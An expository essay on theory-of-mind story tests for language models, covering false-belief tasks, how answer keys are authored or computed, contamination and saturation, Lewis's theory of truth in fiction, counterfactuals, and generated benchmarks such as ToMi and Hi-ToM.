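# Authored stories as tests of reasoning in language models, and the limits of answers fixed by an author

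## What a story test is and where its answers come from

A story test is a test of reasoning in which someone invents a short story and asks a question about it, such as what a character believes, who committed the crime, or what would have happened if one event had gone differently. Psychologists have given such tests to children since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have given them to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating the text that follows it, one word or part of a word at a time.

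Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer matches the correct one exactly. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks use exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

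Exact matching requires an answer key, which is the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct. A key is easy to produce for arithmetic but usually hard to produce for questions about people. Historians may never agree on what a real minister believed on the eve of a real war, because diaries go missing and ministers lie. If the minister is invented, the answer is correct because whoever wrote the story, or the rules that produced it, made it so. An answer of this kind is an authored ground truth. Invented material is common in the field. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.7% use constructed tasks at least in part, and their example is a set of fictional conversations with questions about what the participants believe.

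### The false-belief task

The best-known story test comes from developmental psychology. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner published an experiment on when children grasp that another person can be wrong. As *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* retells it, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the correct answer is the blue cupboard. A child who says "green" has given the chocolate's real location and has not separated what Maxi knows from what the child knows.

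A false-belief question is about what a character thinks after missing a change. It tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, including when they are mistaken. The character has to be mistaken because if Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, his belief would match the facts, and a child could answer correctly just by pointing at the chocolate. Psychologists use the version in which he watches as a control, and children under four usually pass it but fail the false-belief version.

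PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reproduces Wimmer and Perner's abstract. Each child saw two sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases.

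Wimmer and Perner continued the sketches by having the protagonist want either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Since he is wrong about where the object is, his lie will send the rival to it, and his honest advice will send the friend to an empty spot. Children who had passed the first question answered correctly 85% of the time. The correct answer follows from what the protagonist believes, even when the result is the opposite of what he wants.

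Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the task in 1985 to give it to children with autism, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) gives a variant in which Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room, and Anne then hides it under the bed. When Sally returns, she will look on top of the bed first.

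### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is what Ann thinks. A second-order belief is what Ben thinks Ann thinks, and the nesting can continue. Psychologists also speak of a zero-order answer, which is where the object actually is.

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) explains second-order tests using a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Ayla then moves it to the toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate, and the answer is in the drawer.

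This story cannot distinguish between two kinds of error. A child who answers "toy box" may be reporting where the chocolate is, or may have correctly worked out what Murat believes and stopped there. Arslan and colleagues used a modified design in which the mother later comes into the empty room and moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand. The TV stand is then the zero-order answer, the toy box the first-order answer and the drawer the second-order answer. They tested 72 five- and six-year-olds. Only 17% of the answers were correct, and of the wrong ones 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order (the remaining children gave no answer). So most of the children who failed had taken one mind into account, which a story with only two places would not have shown.

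### The letter story

One small story will serve as the running example from here on.

*Mara puts a letter in a drawer while Tom and Ines watch. Mara leaves. Tom moves the letter to a coat as Ines watches. Ines leaves. Tom moves the letter to a vase.*

| | Event | Letter is now in | Mara saw it | Tom saw it | Ines saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara puts the letter in the drawer | drawer | yes | yes | yes |
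| 2 | Mara leaves | drawer | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Tom moves the letter to the coat | coat | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | Ines leaves | coat | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | Tom moves the letter to the vase | vase | no | yes | no |

The last row shows that the letter is really in the vase. Each character believes it is where he or she last saw someone place it, which can be found by reading up that character's column. For Mara that is event 1, so she believes the letter is in the drawer. For Ines it is event 3, so she believes it is in the coat. Tom saw everything and correctly believes it is in the vase.

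For any pair of characters, what one thinks the other thinks depends on the last move that both of them saw, each aware that the other was watching. For Tom and Ines that is event 3, so Tom thinks that Ines thinks the letter is in the coat. He knows that the letter later went into the vase, but he also knows that Ines had left by then. Ines also thinks that Tom thinks the letter is in the coat, but she is wrong about him.

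| | …Mara thinks it is in the | …Tom thinks it is in the | …Ines thinks it is in the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara thinks that… | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Tom thinks that… | drawer | vase | coat |
| Ines thinks that… | drawer | coat | coat |

(The diagonal holds each character's own belief.)

All of this depends on assumptions that readers make without noticing. They assume that characters keep believing what they last saw, and that nobody finds out otherwise by looking through the keyhole or getting a phone call. They also assume that Ines, who has already watched Tom move the letter once, doesn't suspect him of moving it again.

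If we accept the conventions, a person can check all ten questions by hand in a few minutes. One is about the true location, three are about what somebody believes, and six are about what somebody believes about somebody else's belief. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, describe the general pattern, in which a narrative is a sequence of events that produces a sequence of world states. In their formal version, every action has preconditions and effects. For example, Tom can move the letter only if he and the letter are in the same room, and afterwards the letter is somewhere else. The solver starts from the opening state and applies each event in order, updating the state each time. State tracking means keeping that record accurately, including who saw what.

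The record is final because the list of events is complete. The story world, meaning the people, places, events and rules that hold within the story, contains five events because the author wrote five. An investigator looking for a real letter can never treat the list as complete, since a neighbour who saw Ines looking back through the window may turn up next week. The letter story can't gain a witness later, because adding one would make it a different story with its own key.

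### Three ways to get a key

The simplest source of answers is the author. The author may state the answer in the text, as with the vase in the last sentence about the letter, or keep it in a separate solution, such as the final chapter of a detective novel. The answer is then certain to be the one the author intended, but a reader may not be able to work it out from the clues.

A program can also compute the answer key from rules. Getachew and Saparov's StorySim generates the events and then turns them into sentences, so it can work out who believes what directly from the events. If the code is right, the answer to every story follows from the rules. People may not read the prose the way the rules assume, but this can be checked. Getachew and Saparov gave 50 examples each to 12 students who had never seen the task, and their answers matched the computed key 96% of the time on average.

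Where no sentence states the answer and no rule yields it, researchers rely on human readers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, had a language model draft illustrated stories with questions and answers. One human expert corrected them, two more reviewed them independently, and revisions continued until all three agreed. In one story, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts across a noisy shop that he wants a blue robot instead, but she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot to make up for it and tells him the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. The question is why Leo looks surprised when he opens the bag.

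Most readers will work out the answer, but it takes a few sentences to state and no two people will phrase it alike. Exact matching therefore doesn't work, and Chen and colleagues use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's free-form answer. Agreement among a few careful readers also doesn't guarantee that others will reach the same answer. When Chen and colleagues tested people on their text-only stories, participants got every question right in only 25% of the stories that combine belief with desire, as Leo's does. Strict scoring may account for part of that, since one poor "why" answer fails the whole story. Still, 25% is low for an answer key on which three experts had agreed.

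### When the key is right and the test is not

A model can score well for bad reasons even when the answer key is perfect. One is contamination, which means that the model's training text included test items or close copies of them. For example, training a model on web pages that retell the Sally-Anne story and explain the answer contaminates any later test of that model that uses the story. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists some sources of contamination: web pages that quote test questions, artificial training data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. The K2-Horizon developers search their training text for runs of eight words or word pieces that also occur in a benchmark, but they say the search misses paraphrases and translations.

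That gap matters a lot for stories because they are easy to retell. If the letter becomes a key, the drawer becomes a jar and Mara becomes Paul, hardly any run of eight words survives, but the puzzle is the same. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such a retelling a semantic duplicate, meaning a text that has the same logical structure as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

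A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Getachew and Saparov consider a crude one, naming the last place the object went. In the letter story, this gives the right answer for Tom but the wrong one for Mara and Ines. The answers in the second table allow a better shortcut. For any two different characters, the second-order answer is the plain belief of whichever one left first. A reader who noticed this could answer all six second-order questions without considering what one person thinks about another's mind.

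The way to block it is to let someone learn something in secret, as Murat does at the window. The ice-cream van story, a standard second-order test that *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* describes, does this twice. Two characters see a van in the park. Later each hears separately that it has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The first character thinks the second will go to the park, but both know the van is at the church, so the correct answer matches no first-order belief in the story.

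Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the loss of separation into a number. They take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divide it by the standard error of that gap, and compute

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

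Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the scores and the number of questions $n$, but they replace $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose a story test has 400 questions, the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 97%. Then $S$ is about 0.96, and the test gives almost no evidence about which model is better. If the fifth-best model scored 80%, $S$ would be about 0.03. The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, and they can be close even when they are low. Akhtar and colleagues call that "stagnation" and use "saturation" only when the top scores are also near the benchmark's ceiling. Saturation isn't always bad, because if the benchmark is valid, it means models can do the task.

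A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. This is open to question because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, we can't measure an ability directly, as we can a person's height. A model that gives the wrong answer about Ines may have failed to represent her belief, or it may have lost count of the moves. Yi and colleagues separate the two by having a program track the state and give the model the finished record. Errors that disappear were state-tracking errors, and a benchmark on which most errors disappear was mainly a test of state tracking. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

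### Questions about what did not happen

Every question so far has been about events on the list. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if some event had been different. For example, if Tom had not moved the letter the second time, it would be in the coat, as we can see by removing event 5 and reading the table again. Now suppose Ines had stayed in the room. If Tom had still moved the letter to the vase, she would have seen him do it and would now believe it is there. But we can't tell from the five sentences whether he would have moved it with her watching, because they give no reason for him to move it at all.

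## What a story settles and what it leaves open

The letter story doesn't mention Mara's beliefs or Tom's motives, yet readers can answer questions about her beliefs and not about his motives. Whoever writes the answer key needs a principle that separates the two cases. Philosophers have looked for one since the 1970s in work on truth in fiction, most of which starts from a paper by David Lewis.

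### More is true in a story than its author wrote

Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, or that he lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but both seem true in the stories. Doyle put Holmes in Baker Street, which is nearer to Paddington on the map of London. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) explained such truths with possible worlds.

A possible world is a way things could have been, complete in every detail. In some of these worlds, a real Dr Watson publishes the Holmes stories, word for word, as an honest record of what he saw. There are many such candidates for what the stories describe, because Doyle left many details open and the worlds differ on those details.

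*Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) sets out the three rules that Lewis considered. The simplest, Analysis 0, counts a claim as true in a story if it holds at every candidate world. This rule counts too few claims as true. At some candidate worlds for the letter story, Mara reads minds, or a neighbour phones her with the news. She then knows that the letter is in the vase, so "Mara thinks it is in the drawer" doesn't hold at every candidate world, and even the most basic false-belief question has no answer under Analysis 0.

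Lewis therefore ranked the candidates by how closely they resemble a standard. He offered two, now usually known by the names the philosopher Kendall Walton gave them.

The Reality Principle (Lewis's Analysis 1) takes our world as the standard. A claim is true in the story if some candidate where it holds is more like our world, on balance, than any candidate where it doesn't. People in our world can't read minds and don't usually get phone calls about other people's letters, so Mara thinks the letter is in the drawer.

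The Mutual Belief Principle (Analysis 2) starts from the beliefs of the community where the story originated. It counts only overt beliefs, meaning that almost everyone holds them, almost everyone believes that almost everyone holds them, and so on. A belief world is one where all the overt beliefs are true. A claim is true in the story if, for every belief world, some candidate where the claim holds is closer to that belief world than any candidate where it doesn't.

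The two principles agree about the letter story, but *Fictional truth*, a defence of the Reality Principle, discusses a case of Walton's in which they disagree. In a culture where everyone believes that the earth is flat, a storyteller makes up a story about mariners who sail far out to sea, and never mentions the shape of the earth. The mariners could fall off the edge according to the Mutual Belief Principle, but not according to the Reality Principle, because our planet is round and nothing in the story changes that. An answer key that gives either answer is therefore right by one principle and wrong by the other.

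*Fictional truth* replies that if the storyteller and his audience take the precipice for granted, he has communicated it without stating it. The precipice then counts among the facts the Reality Principle starts from, so the answer is that they could fall. The two principles now give the same answer, but the person writing the answer key must first decide what the storyteller communicated.

A Holmes story raises the same problem. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing a bell rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes a 1970 *Scientific American* article in which Carl Gans objects that the snake, a Russell's viper, can't climb ropes, so that "the case remains open." Lewis thought this was evidence against the Reality Principle, which seems to make Holmes wrong. But *Fictional truth* points out that Watson affirms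 Holmes's account at the end. If readers trust Watson, the climb is a fact of the story, and vipers can climb ropes in its world. An answer key would then follow Watson's account despite Gans's objection.

### Whose knowledge counts

Each principle creates a problem for anyone who wants to treat the author as the authority on the answers. *Fictional truth* gives the example of Katerina Ivanovna, who has consumption in *Crime and Punishment*. Dostoevsky wrote the novel before anyone discovered that a bacterium causes the disease. Yet it seems right that modern medicine could have treated her, which means that her illness has a cause he didn't know about. If so, an author can be wrong about his own story. A model could answer correctly by the Reality Principle and be marked wrong because the author's answer key is out of date.

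The Reality Principle also brings in facts that seem to have nothing to do with the story. Badura and Berto complain that, under this principle, it is true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 presidential election.

The Mutual Belief Principle avoids both results, but it brings the community's prejudices into the story. Badura and Berto repeat a case in which Kurt, an opponent of the Nazis, writes a novel in Nazi Germany with a Jewish hero and a Nazi villain. If it is an overt belief in Kurt's community that Jews are inferior, the principle makes it true in his novel that the hero is the lesser human being. This seems clearly false in the novel.

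Little of this matters for a test story written last year about drawers and coats, because the author, readers and model developers share the beliefs that the answer depends on. It matters much more when researchers build a test from old fiction.

### The view that only stated things are true

*Explicitism about Truth in Fiction* (D'Alessandro, 2016) rejects the assumption, shared by both principles, that a story can have truths that don't follow from its text. It argues that something is true in a story only if the author stated it or it follows from the author's statements by logic or by the meanings of the words. Some statements are still false in the story, since characters lie and narrators make mistakes. On this view, it isn't true in the stories that Holmes has two nostrils, because nothing stated in them entails it.

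D'Alessandro's argument starts from the premise that a sequel can settle anything an earlier book left unstated, however bizarrely. When Tolkien wrote *The Lord of the Rings*, he made it true in *The Hobbit* that the ring Bilbo finds is the One Ring. Tolstoy could have followed *War and Peace* with a book in which conspirators from the Andromeda galaxy had arranged Pierre and Natasha's marriage. Readers might have found it silly, but the two books would have been consistent. D'Alessandro concludes that it was never true in *War and Peace* that no aliens were involved, because then the sequel would have contradicted it.

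A sequel to the letter story could likewise reveal that Mara was watching through the keyhole. An explicitist answer key would therefore contain the letter's final location and very little else, with no answer for what Mara believes. D'Alessandro allows that readers should make the ordinary assumption until an author corrects them. A test could keep its false-belief question by asking what a reader should assume Mara believes.

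García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, answers that the mere possibility of a later correction doesn't make a claim untrue now. D'Alessandro concedes that the argument from possible corrections also threatens explicitism. A sequel could overturn any sentence in the earlier book by revealing that its narrator was deluded. By that reasoning, nothing is true in fiction, except perhaps the truths of logic. D'Alessandro admits to "certain nihilist leanings" in that direction.

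I find the sequel argument unconvincing for test stories, which don't get sequels.

An author can also close the gap by stating that nobody else is involved and that the characters learn about the letter only by watching. Mara's belief then follows from what the text states, so even an explicitist can accept it.

### Gaps, contradictions and liars

Doyle never gave the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the Scotland Yard detective in the Holmes stories. It is O at some of the closest candidate worlds but not others, so on Lewis's account neither "it is O" nor "it isn't O" is true in the stories. Blumberg and Holguín (2024) disagree, arguing in *Fictional Reality* that every meaningful question about a story has an answer, even how many hairs Holmes has on his head, and that we need such a theory to explain how people talk about what others believe or hope about fiction. Even if they are right,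 nobody could put the number of hairs in an answer key, because Doyle never chose one.

García-Carpintero discusses two ways for a story to leave something open. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess reports ghosts. Critics still dispute whether the house is haunted or she is ill, and a reader may imagine either. The Sherlock Holmes stories leave Inspector Lestrade's blood type open in a different way, because a reader who imagines a particular type adds something that doesn't belong. A fair answer key would accept either reading of James if it is defended, but for the blood type it would accept only "the story leaves this open".

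A story that contradicts itself raises a different problem. Doyle gave Watson one war wound, but put it in the shoulder in one place and in the leg in another. No possible world fits both, so every claim is vacuously true in the stories by Lewis's definitions. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) divides an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and considers what is true in each. Lewis had first suggested the method of intersection, by which a claim is true in the whole story if it is true in every fragment. Watson then has a wound but no particular place for it. By 1983 he preferred the method of union, by which a claim is true in the whole story if it is true in at least one fragment. "Shoulder" and "leg" are then both correct answers, but "shoulder and leg" is wrong because no fragment contains both.

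Lewis changed his mind because intersection discards things that the author explicitly wrote. But under union, two correct answers no longer guarantee the conclusion that follows from them together. A test in which a model must build each answer on the previous ones would therefore not work on a story like this.

Neither method works when the contradiction is essential to the story. In Graham Priest's story *Sylvan's Box*, the narrator opens a box that is completely empty and also has a figurine in it. Every consistent fragment of the story leaves out either the emptiness or the figurine. Badura and Berto add impossible worlds, where contradictions can hold, and rank all worlds by how plausible a community of readers finds them. When these readers read a sentence, they move every world where it is true ahead of every world where it is false, and otherwise keep the order the same. A claim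 is true in the story exactly when it holds at all the most plausible worlds that fit both the full text and the beliefs these readers share. At those worlds the box is both empty and occupied, but Priest isn't floating in a tutu, even though in classical logic any claim follows from a contradiction.

An answer key based on Badura and Berto's account would therefore accept "empty and occupied", but hardly any inference would be guaranteed to work in every story. The answers also depend on whose ranking counts. Badura and Berto use the community that interprets the story, while Lewis used the one that produced it. Their model gives priority to the author's ranking, a choice they admit is open to challenge. Anyone who built a key this way would have to specify which readers are interpreting the story.

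The discussion so far has assumed that the narrator is telling the truth. When the narrator might not be, *Fictional truth* argues that a reader must first decide what the story's basic facts are. In *The Turn of the Screw*, they could include the ghosts or only the governess's reports of them. The Reality Principle can fill in the rest on either reading, but it can't determine which reading is right. This answers the objection that the principle settles the dispute much too easily, by inferring that the governess is ill because our world has no ghosts.

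Lewis discusses a song in which an old stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything. If a reader is asked whether Dave really is the best, the right answer is no, because the singer is playing a man who tells lies. Lewis admitted that he couldn't explain how pretending to be Dave, who is himself pretending to tell the truth, differs from pretending to be a Dave who really is telling the truth.

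A narrator can also be honest but wrong. If Ines told the letter story, her account would end when she left, with the letter in the coat. Test authors usually avoid this problem by using a nameless narrator whom everyone believes.

### Comparing models with Lewis's theory

Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned Lewis's three analyses into answer keys and checked how well models' judgements fitted each. They used two German short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's *Das Brot*. One of them wrote sentences about each story and the other labelled them true or false under each analysis. They kept the sentences on which they agreed, between 68 and 74 for each story and analysis. Four of their examples concern *Amerika*, in which a man arrives in the New World and remembers his former lover Anna:

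| Sentence | Analysis 0 | Reality Principle | Mutual Belief Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was once the narrator's lover. | true | true | true |
| The narrator hated the smell of Anna's hair. | false | false | false |
| Anna's olfactory profile can be precisely determined. | false | true | false |
| The Emperor of Austria-Hungary is named Franz Joseph. | false | false | true |

The third sentence depends on modern knowledge and the fourth on what Schnitzler's contemporaries knew. The label for the emperor under the Reality Principle is questionable. Pichler and Pagel based the answer key for that principle on what is known to be the case now, and Austria-Hungary no longer has an emperor. But Lewis's standard is the actual world, including its past, and Franz Joseph was emperor when Schnitzler wrote.

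They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 Next, Ministral 14B and a Gemini Flash model, which they call 2.0 in one place and 3 in another. Each model read the whole story and judged one sentence at a time. In a plain prompt, they asked only whether the sentence was true or false with respect to the text. In a theory prompt, they added Lewis's definition. A third prompt, in which the model had to complete a sentence with the label, worked badly throughout. The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both wrong labels and missed ones. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about 0.4.

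Gemini did best in every setting. Its top scores on *Amerika* were 1.000 for Analysis 0, 0.916 for the Reality Principle and 0.905 for the Mutual Belief Principle. On *Das Brot* they were 0.986, 0.841 and 0.868. Adding Lewis's definitions to the prompt mostly lowered scores. Averaged over the models, the theory prompts scored 0.674 on *Amerika* and 0.656 on *Das Brot*, while the plain prompt scored 0.822 and 0.828. The models differed widely, and on one theory prompt Gemini was perfect while Claude failed completely.

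The plain prompt is identical for all three analyses, so it doesn't indicate which key will be used for scoring. Good scores on all three mostly reflect overlap between the keys, as with Anna the lover, and don't show that the models follow Lewis by default. Testing that would require separate scores for the sentences whose labels differ between analyses, which Pichler and Pagel don't report.

Two labels are also too few for Lewis's theory. Under Analysis 0 the emperor's name is marked "false", although the story leaves it open. A separate task in the same study, based on the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser's idea of gaps in a text, had a third label for things the text doesn't fully articulate, such as "Anna left the first-person narrator". The best scores on that task were 0.752 and 0.783, on 60 sentences per story. Guessing correctly is harder with three labels than with two, so the lower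 scores don't by themselves show that models are bad at noticing gaps.

Pichler and Pagel call their results indicative. They ran each Lewis condition only twice, and they dropped the sentences they disagreed about, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The scores are for four models available by March 2026, and newer models would have to be tested separately.

### What would have happened

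Lewis's account of fiction grew out of his work on counterfactuals. It was for a time a section of his 1973 book on counterfactuals, according to the University of Manchester's *Letter of the month October 2018* (2018). On his closest-world account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and C doesn't. If A is everything that happens in a story, this account is very nearly the Reality Principle.

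*Fictional truth* uses an example from the philosopher Kit Fine to explain why "closer" can't just mean more similar overall. If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and a small miracle stops the missiles looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered that the relevant worlds match ours until shortly before the event, then follow laws as much like ours as possible, but needn't resemble ours afterwards.

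For the letter story, that means keeping everything up to Mara's exit, having her stay, and letting Tom act in character. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a way to calculate the result. It needs a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable is determined by others. There are three steps:

1. Infer the background facts from what actually happened.
2. Change the event in question, and leave the other equations alone.
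3. Recompute everything that depends on it.

Let $M=1$ if Mara stays and $M=0$ if she leaves. Let $T=1$ if Tom moves the letter to the coat and $T=0$ if he doesn't. The background fact is Tom's attitude: $U=1$ if he refuses to touch the letter in front of Mara, and $U=0$ if he doesn't care. Suppose the author supplies the equation

$$T = 1 - UM.$$

We first take a different story, in which Mara stays and Tom leaves the letter alone. Then $M=1$ and $T=0$, so $0 = 1-U$ and $U=1$. Keeping $U=1$ and changing $M$ to 0 gives $T=1$, so if Mara had left, Tom would have moved the letter.

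In the actual story, Mara leaves and Tom moves the letter, so $M=0$ and $T=1$. The equation becomes $1 = 1 - 0$, which is true whether $U$ is 0 or 1. We therefore learn nothing about Tom from the first step, and the last step gives $T=1$ for one kind of Tom and $T=0$ for the other.

### One text, two causal models

The trouble doesn't come from that particular equation. If Tom's choice depends on nothing except whether Mara stays, there are exactly four rules he could be following:

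| Rule | Mara leaves ($M=0$) | Mara stays ($M=1$) | Fits the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=0$ | doesn't move it | doesn't move it | no |
| $T=M$ | doesn't move it | moves it | no |
| $T=1$ | moves it | moves it | yes |
| $T=1-M$ | moves it | doesn't move it | yes |

The text rules out two of them. The two that remain, $T=1$ and $T=1-M$, both fit everything that happened but differ on what would have happened if Mara had stayed. A method that takes only the text must give the same answer for both Toms, because the text is the same, so it will be wrong about one of them. No human reader, and no model of any size, can always answer correctly from the text alone.

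Adding characters makes the rule behind Tom's choice harder to determine. If his choice could depend on $n$ yes-or-no conditions, there are $2^n$ combinations of conditions and $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. A single event shows what he does under one combination, which eliminates half the rules. For any other combination, half of the remaining rules have Tom move the letter and half have him leave it. With two conditions, such as whether Mara stays and whether Ines stays, eight of the sixteen rules remain, and they split four to four on each of the other three combinations.

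Readers assume that authors mention things for a reason. *Fictional truth* discusses Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, where a newspaper headline reports the suicide of an unnamed woman on a Channel boat. Everyone takes her to be Mrs Verloc, because Conrad would have had no reason to mention a stranger. A reader might object that Mara's exit must also be there for a reason, since Tom did nothing until she had gone. But a false-belief story already needs her to leave so that she misses the move, so the exit would be there under either rule.

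The author can settle the matter with one more sentence. Adding *Tom wanted to keep the letter from Mara and would never touch it while she was in the room* eliminates $T=1$, so he would have left the letter in the drawer. Adding *Tom needed the letter in the coat and would have put it there whoever was watching* instead eliminates $T=1-M$, so he would have put it in the coat.

Some counterfactual questions can be answered without adding a sentence to the story. One example is whether Mara would have known where the letter was if she had stayed and watched throughout. She would have, because she would have seen Tom move it to the coat under $T=1$ and seen it stay in the drawer under $T=1-M$. A question like this can go into an answer key without deciding which rule Tom follows, because the answer is the same under every rule that fits the text.

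A vote among readers can't settle the other questions. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers think Tom would have left the letter alone and 30 think he would have moved it. That split measures how far readers agree about a man whose motives they haven't been told. Asking ten thousand people would estimate the 70% more precisely, but both rules would still fit the text. If the majority answer became the key, readers would average 70% on the question without misreading the story, and a model that always got such questions right would be good at predicting votes.

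The Mutual Belief Principle lets shared beliefs settle what is true in a story only if they are overt, meaning that almost everyone holds them and almost everyone knows that the others do. If the belief that people move other people's letters only in secret met this condition, Lewis could count it as part of the background. A belief that 30% of readers reject does not meet it, so the principle does not justify the vote.

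## Stories written by a program that also computes the answers

Nobody could say what Tom would have done in front of Mara until the author added a sentence about his motives. Someone who writes a program to generate stories has to settle such points beforehand, because the program can only run the rules it is given. It keeps a record of where everything is and what each character believes, updates the record after every event, and prints the story with its answer key.

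### The record behind the story

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, define such a record for their generator, ExploreToM. At any moment the story has a state with three parts: the world state $ws$ (what is physically true), the first-order beliefs $b_1$ and the second-order beliefs $b_2$. An action is a function that turns one state into the next:

$$a(ws, b_1, b_2) = (ws', b_1', b_2').$$

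In the worked example, Beth leaves the kitchen, which she can do only if she is in it. Everyone in the kitchen, including Beth, witnesses this, so each of them now believes that she has left and that the other witnesses believe it too. Everyone elsewhere still believes that she is in the kitchen, and the witnesses assume that these people believe this.

The same pattern gives a rule for the letter. Let $W$ be the set of people in the room when Tom moves it to a new place $x$. Then $ws'(\text{letter}) = x$, and for any characters $p$ and $q$

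$$b_1'(p) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } p \in W \\ b_1(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad b_2'(p,q) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } p \in W \text{ and } q \in W \\ b_2(p,q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When Tom moves the letter to the coat, $W$ contains Tom and Ines. The program writes "coat" into both their beliefs and into what each thinks the other thinks, and leaves Mara's entries at "drawer". When he moves it to the vase, $W$ contains only Tom, so his belief becomes "vase" but $b_2(\text{Tom}, \text{Ines})$ stays at "coat". The final table of beliefs matches the one a careful reader can work out by hand.

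The questions come from templates. For "Where does Tom think Ines will look for the letter?", the program looks up $b_2(\text{Tom}, \text{Ines})$ and prints "coat", so nobody has to read the story to produce the answer key. Questions that nest more beliefs need bigger tables. With five characters, a full table of fourth-order beliefs about one object has $5^4 = 625$ entries.

### From ToMi to Hi-ToM

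*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, a set of generated variations on the Sally-Anne test. In the simplest stories, Anne moves an object and Sally leaves the room, in random order. Sally ends up with a false belief about where the object is only if she leaves first. In longer stories, Sally may come back. If Anne has left by then, Sally can find the object in its new place without Anne knowing, so Anne is wrong about what Sally thinks. The program also inserts distractions, such as a third character who wanders in and out or a remark that somebody hates a container.

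Le and colleagues generated stories and discarded the surplus until they had equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. This balancing made sense because random stories rarely test theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues later sampled stories at random from ToMi's three actions (entering, leaving and moving an object). Only 13% of the stories with two people and two moves had any question whose answer depended on which character it was about, and only 32% of those with four people and four moves did.

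ToMi's stories were also predictable because the correct answer was always one of the last two containers in the story, as He, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *HI-TOM*. Their benchmark, Hi-ToM, has five characters in every story and spreads the answers evenly. Its questions run from order zero, where the object really is, to order four, where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

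Hi-ToM's characters also make deceptive statements to each other after leaving the room, so the program needs a rule about whom they trust. A listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Suppose Tom finally leaves too and tells Mara that the letter is in a hat. She believes him, because he left after her. If she passes this on to Ines, Ines ignores it, because Mara left before Ines did. Few readers would guess this rule, so every story comes with a list of assumptions that includes it. The list also warns that all the characters tend to lie, which gives them reason to distrust even a speaker who left later.

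He and colleagues tested four models in 2023. The best, GPT-4, answered 58% of questions correctly when it gave only an answer and 60% when it reasoned step by step. They also computed a stricter score, which gives credit for a question only if the model has answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. That score fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. GPT-4 often stopped at a lower order than the question required. It gave the same answer to the second-order question as to the first-order one 72% of the time, although the correct answers are the same in only 31% of cases. Most of the five-year-olds who failed Arslan and colleagues' chocolate story made the same mistake.

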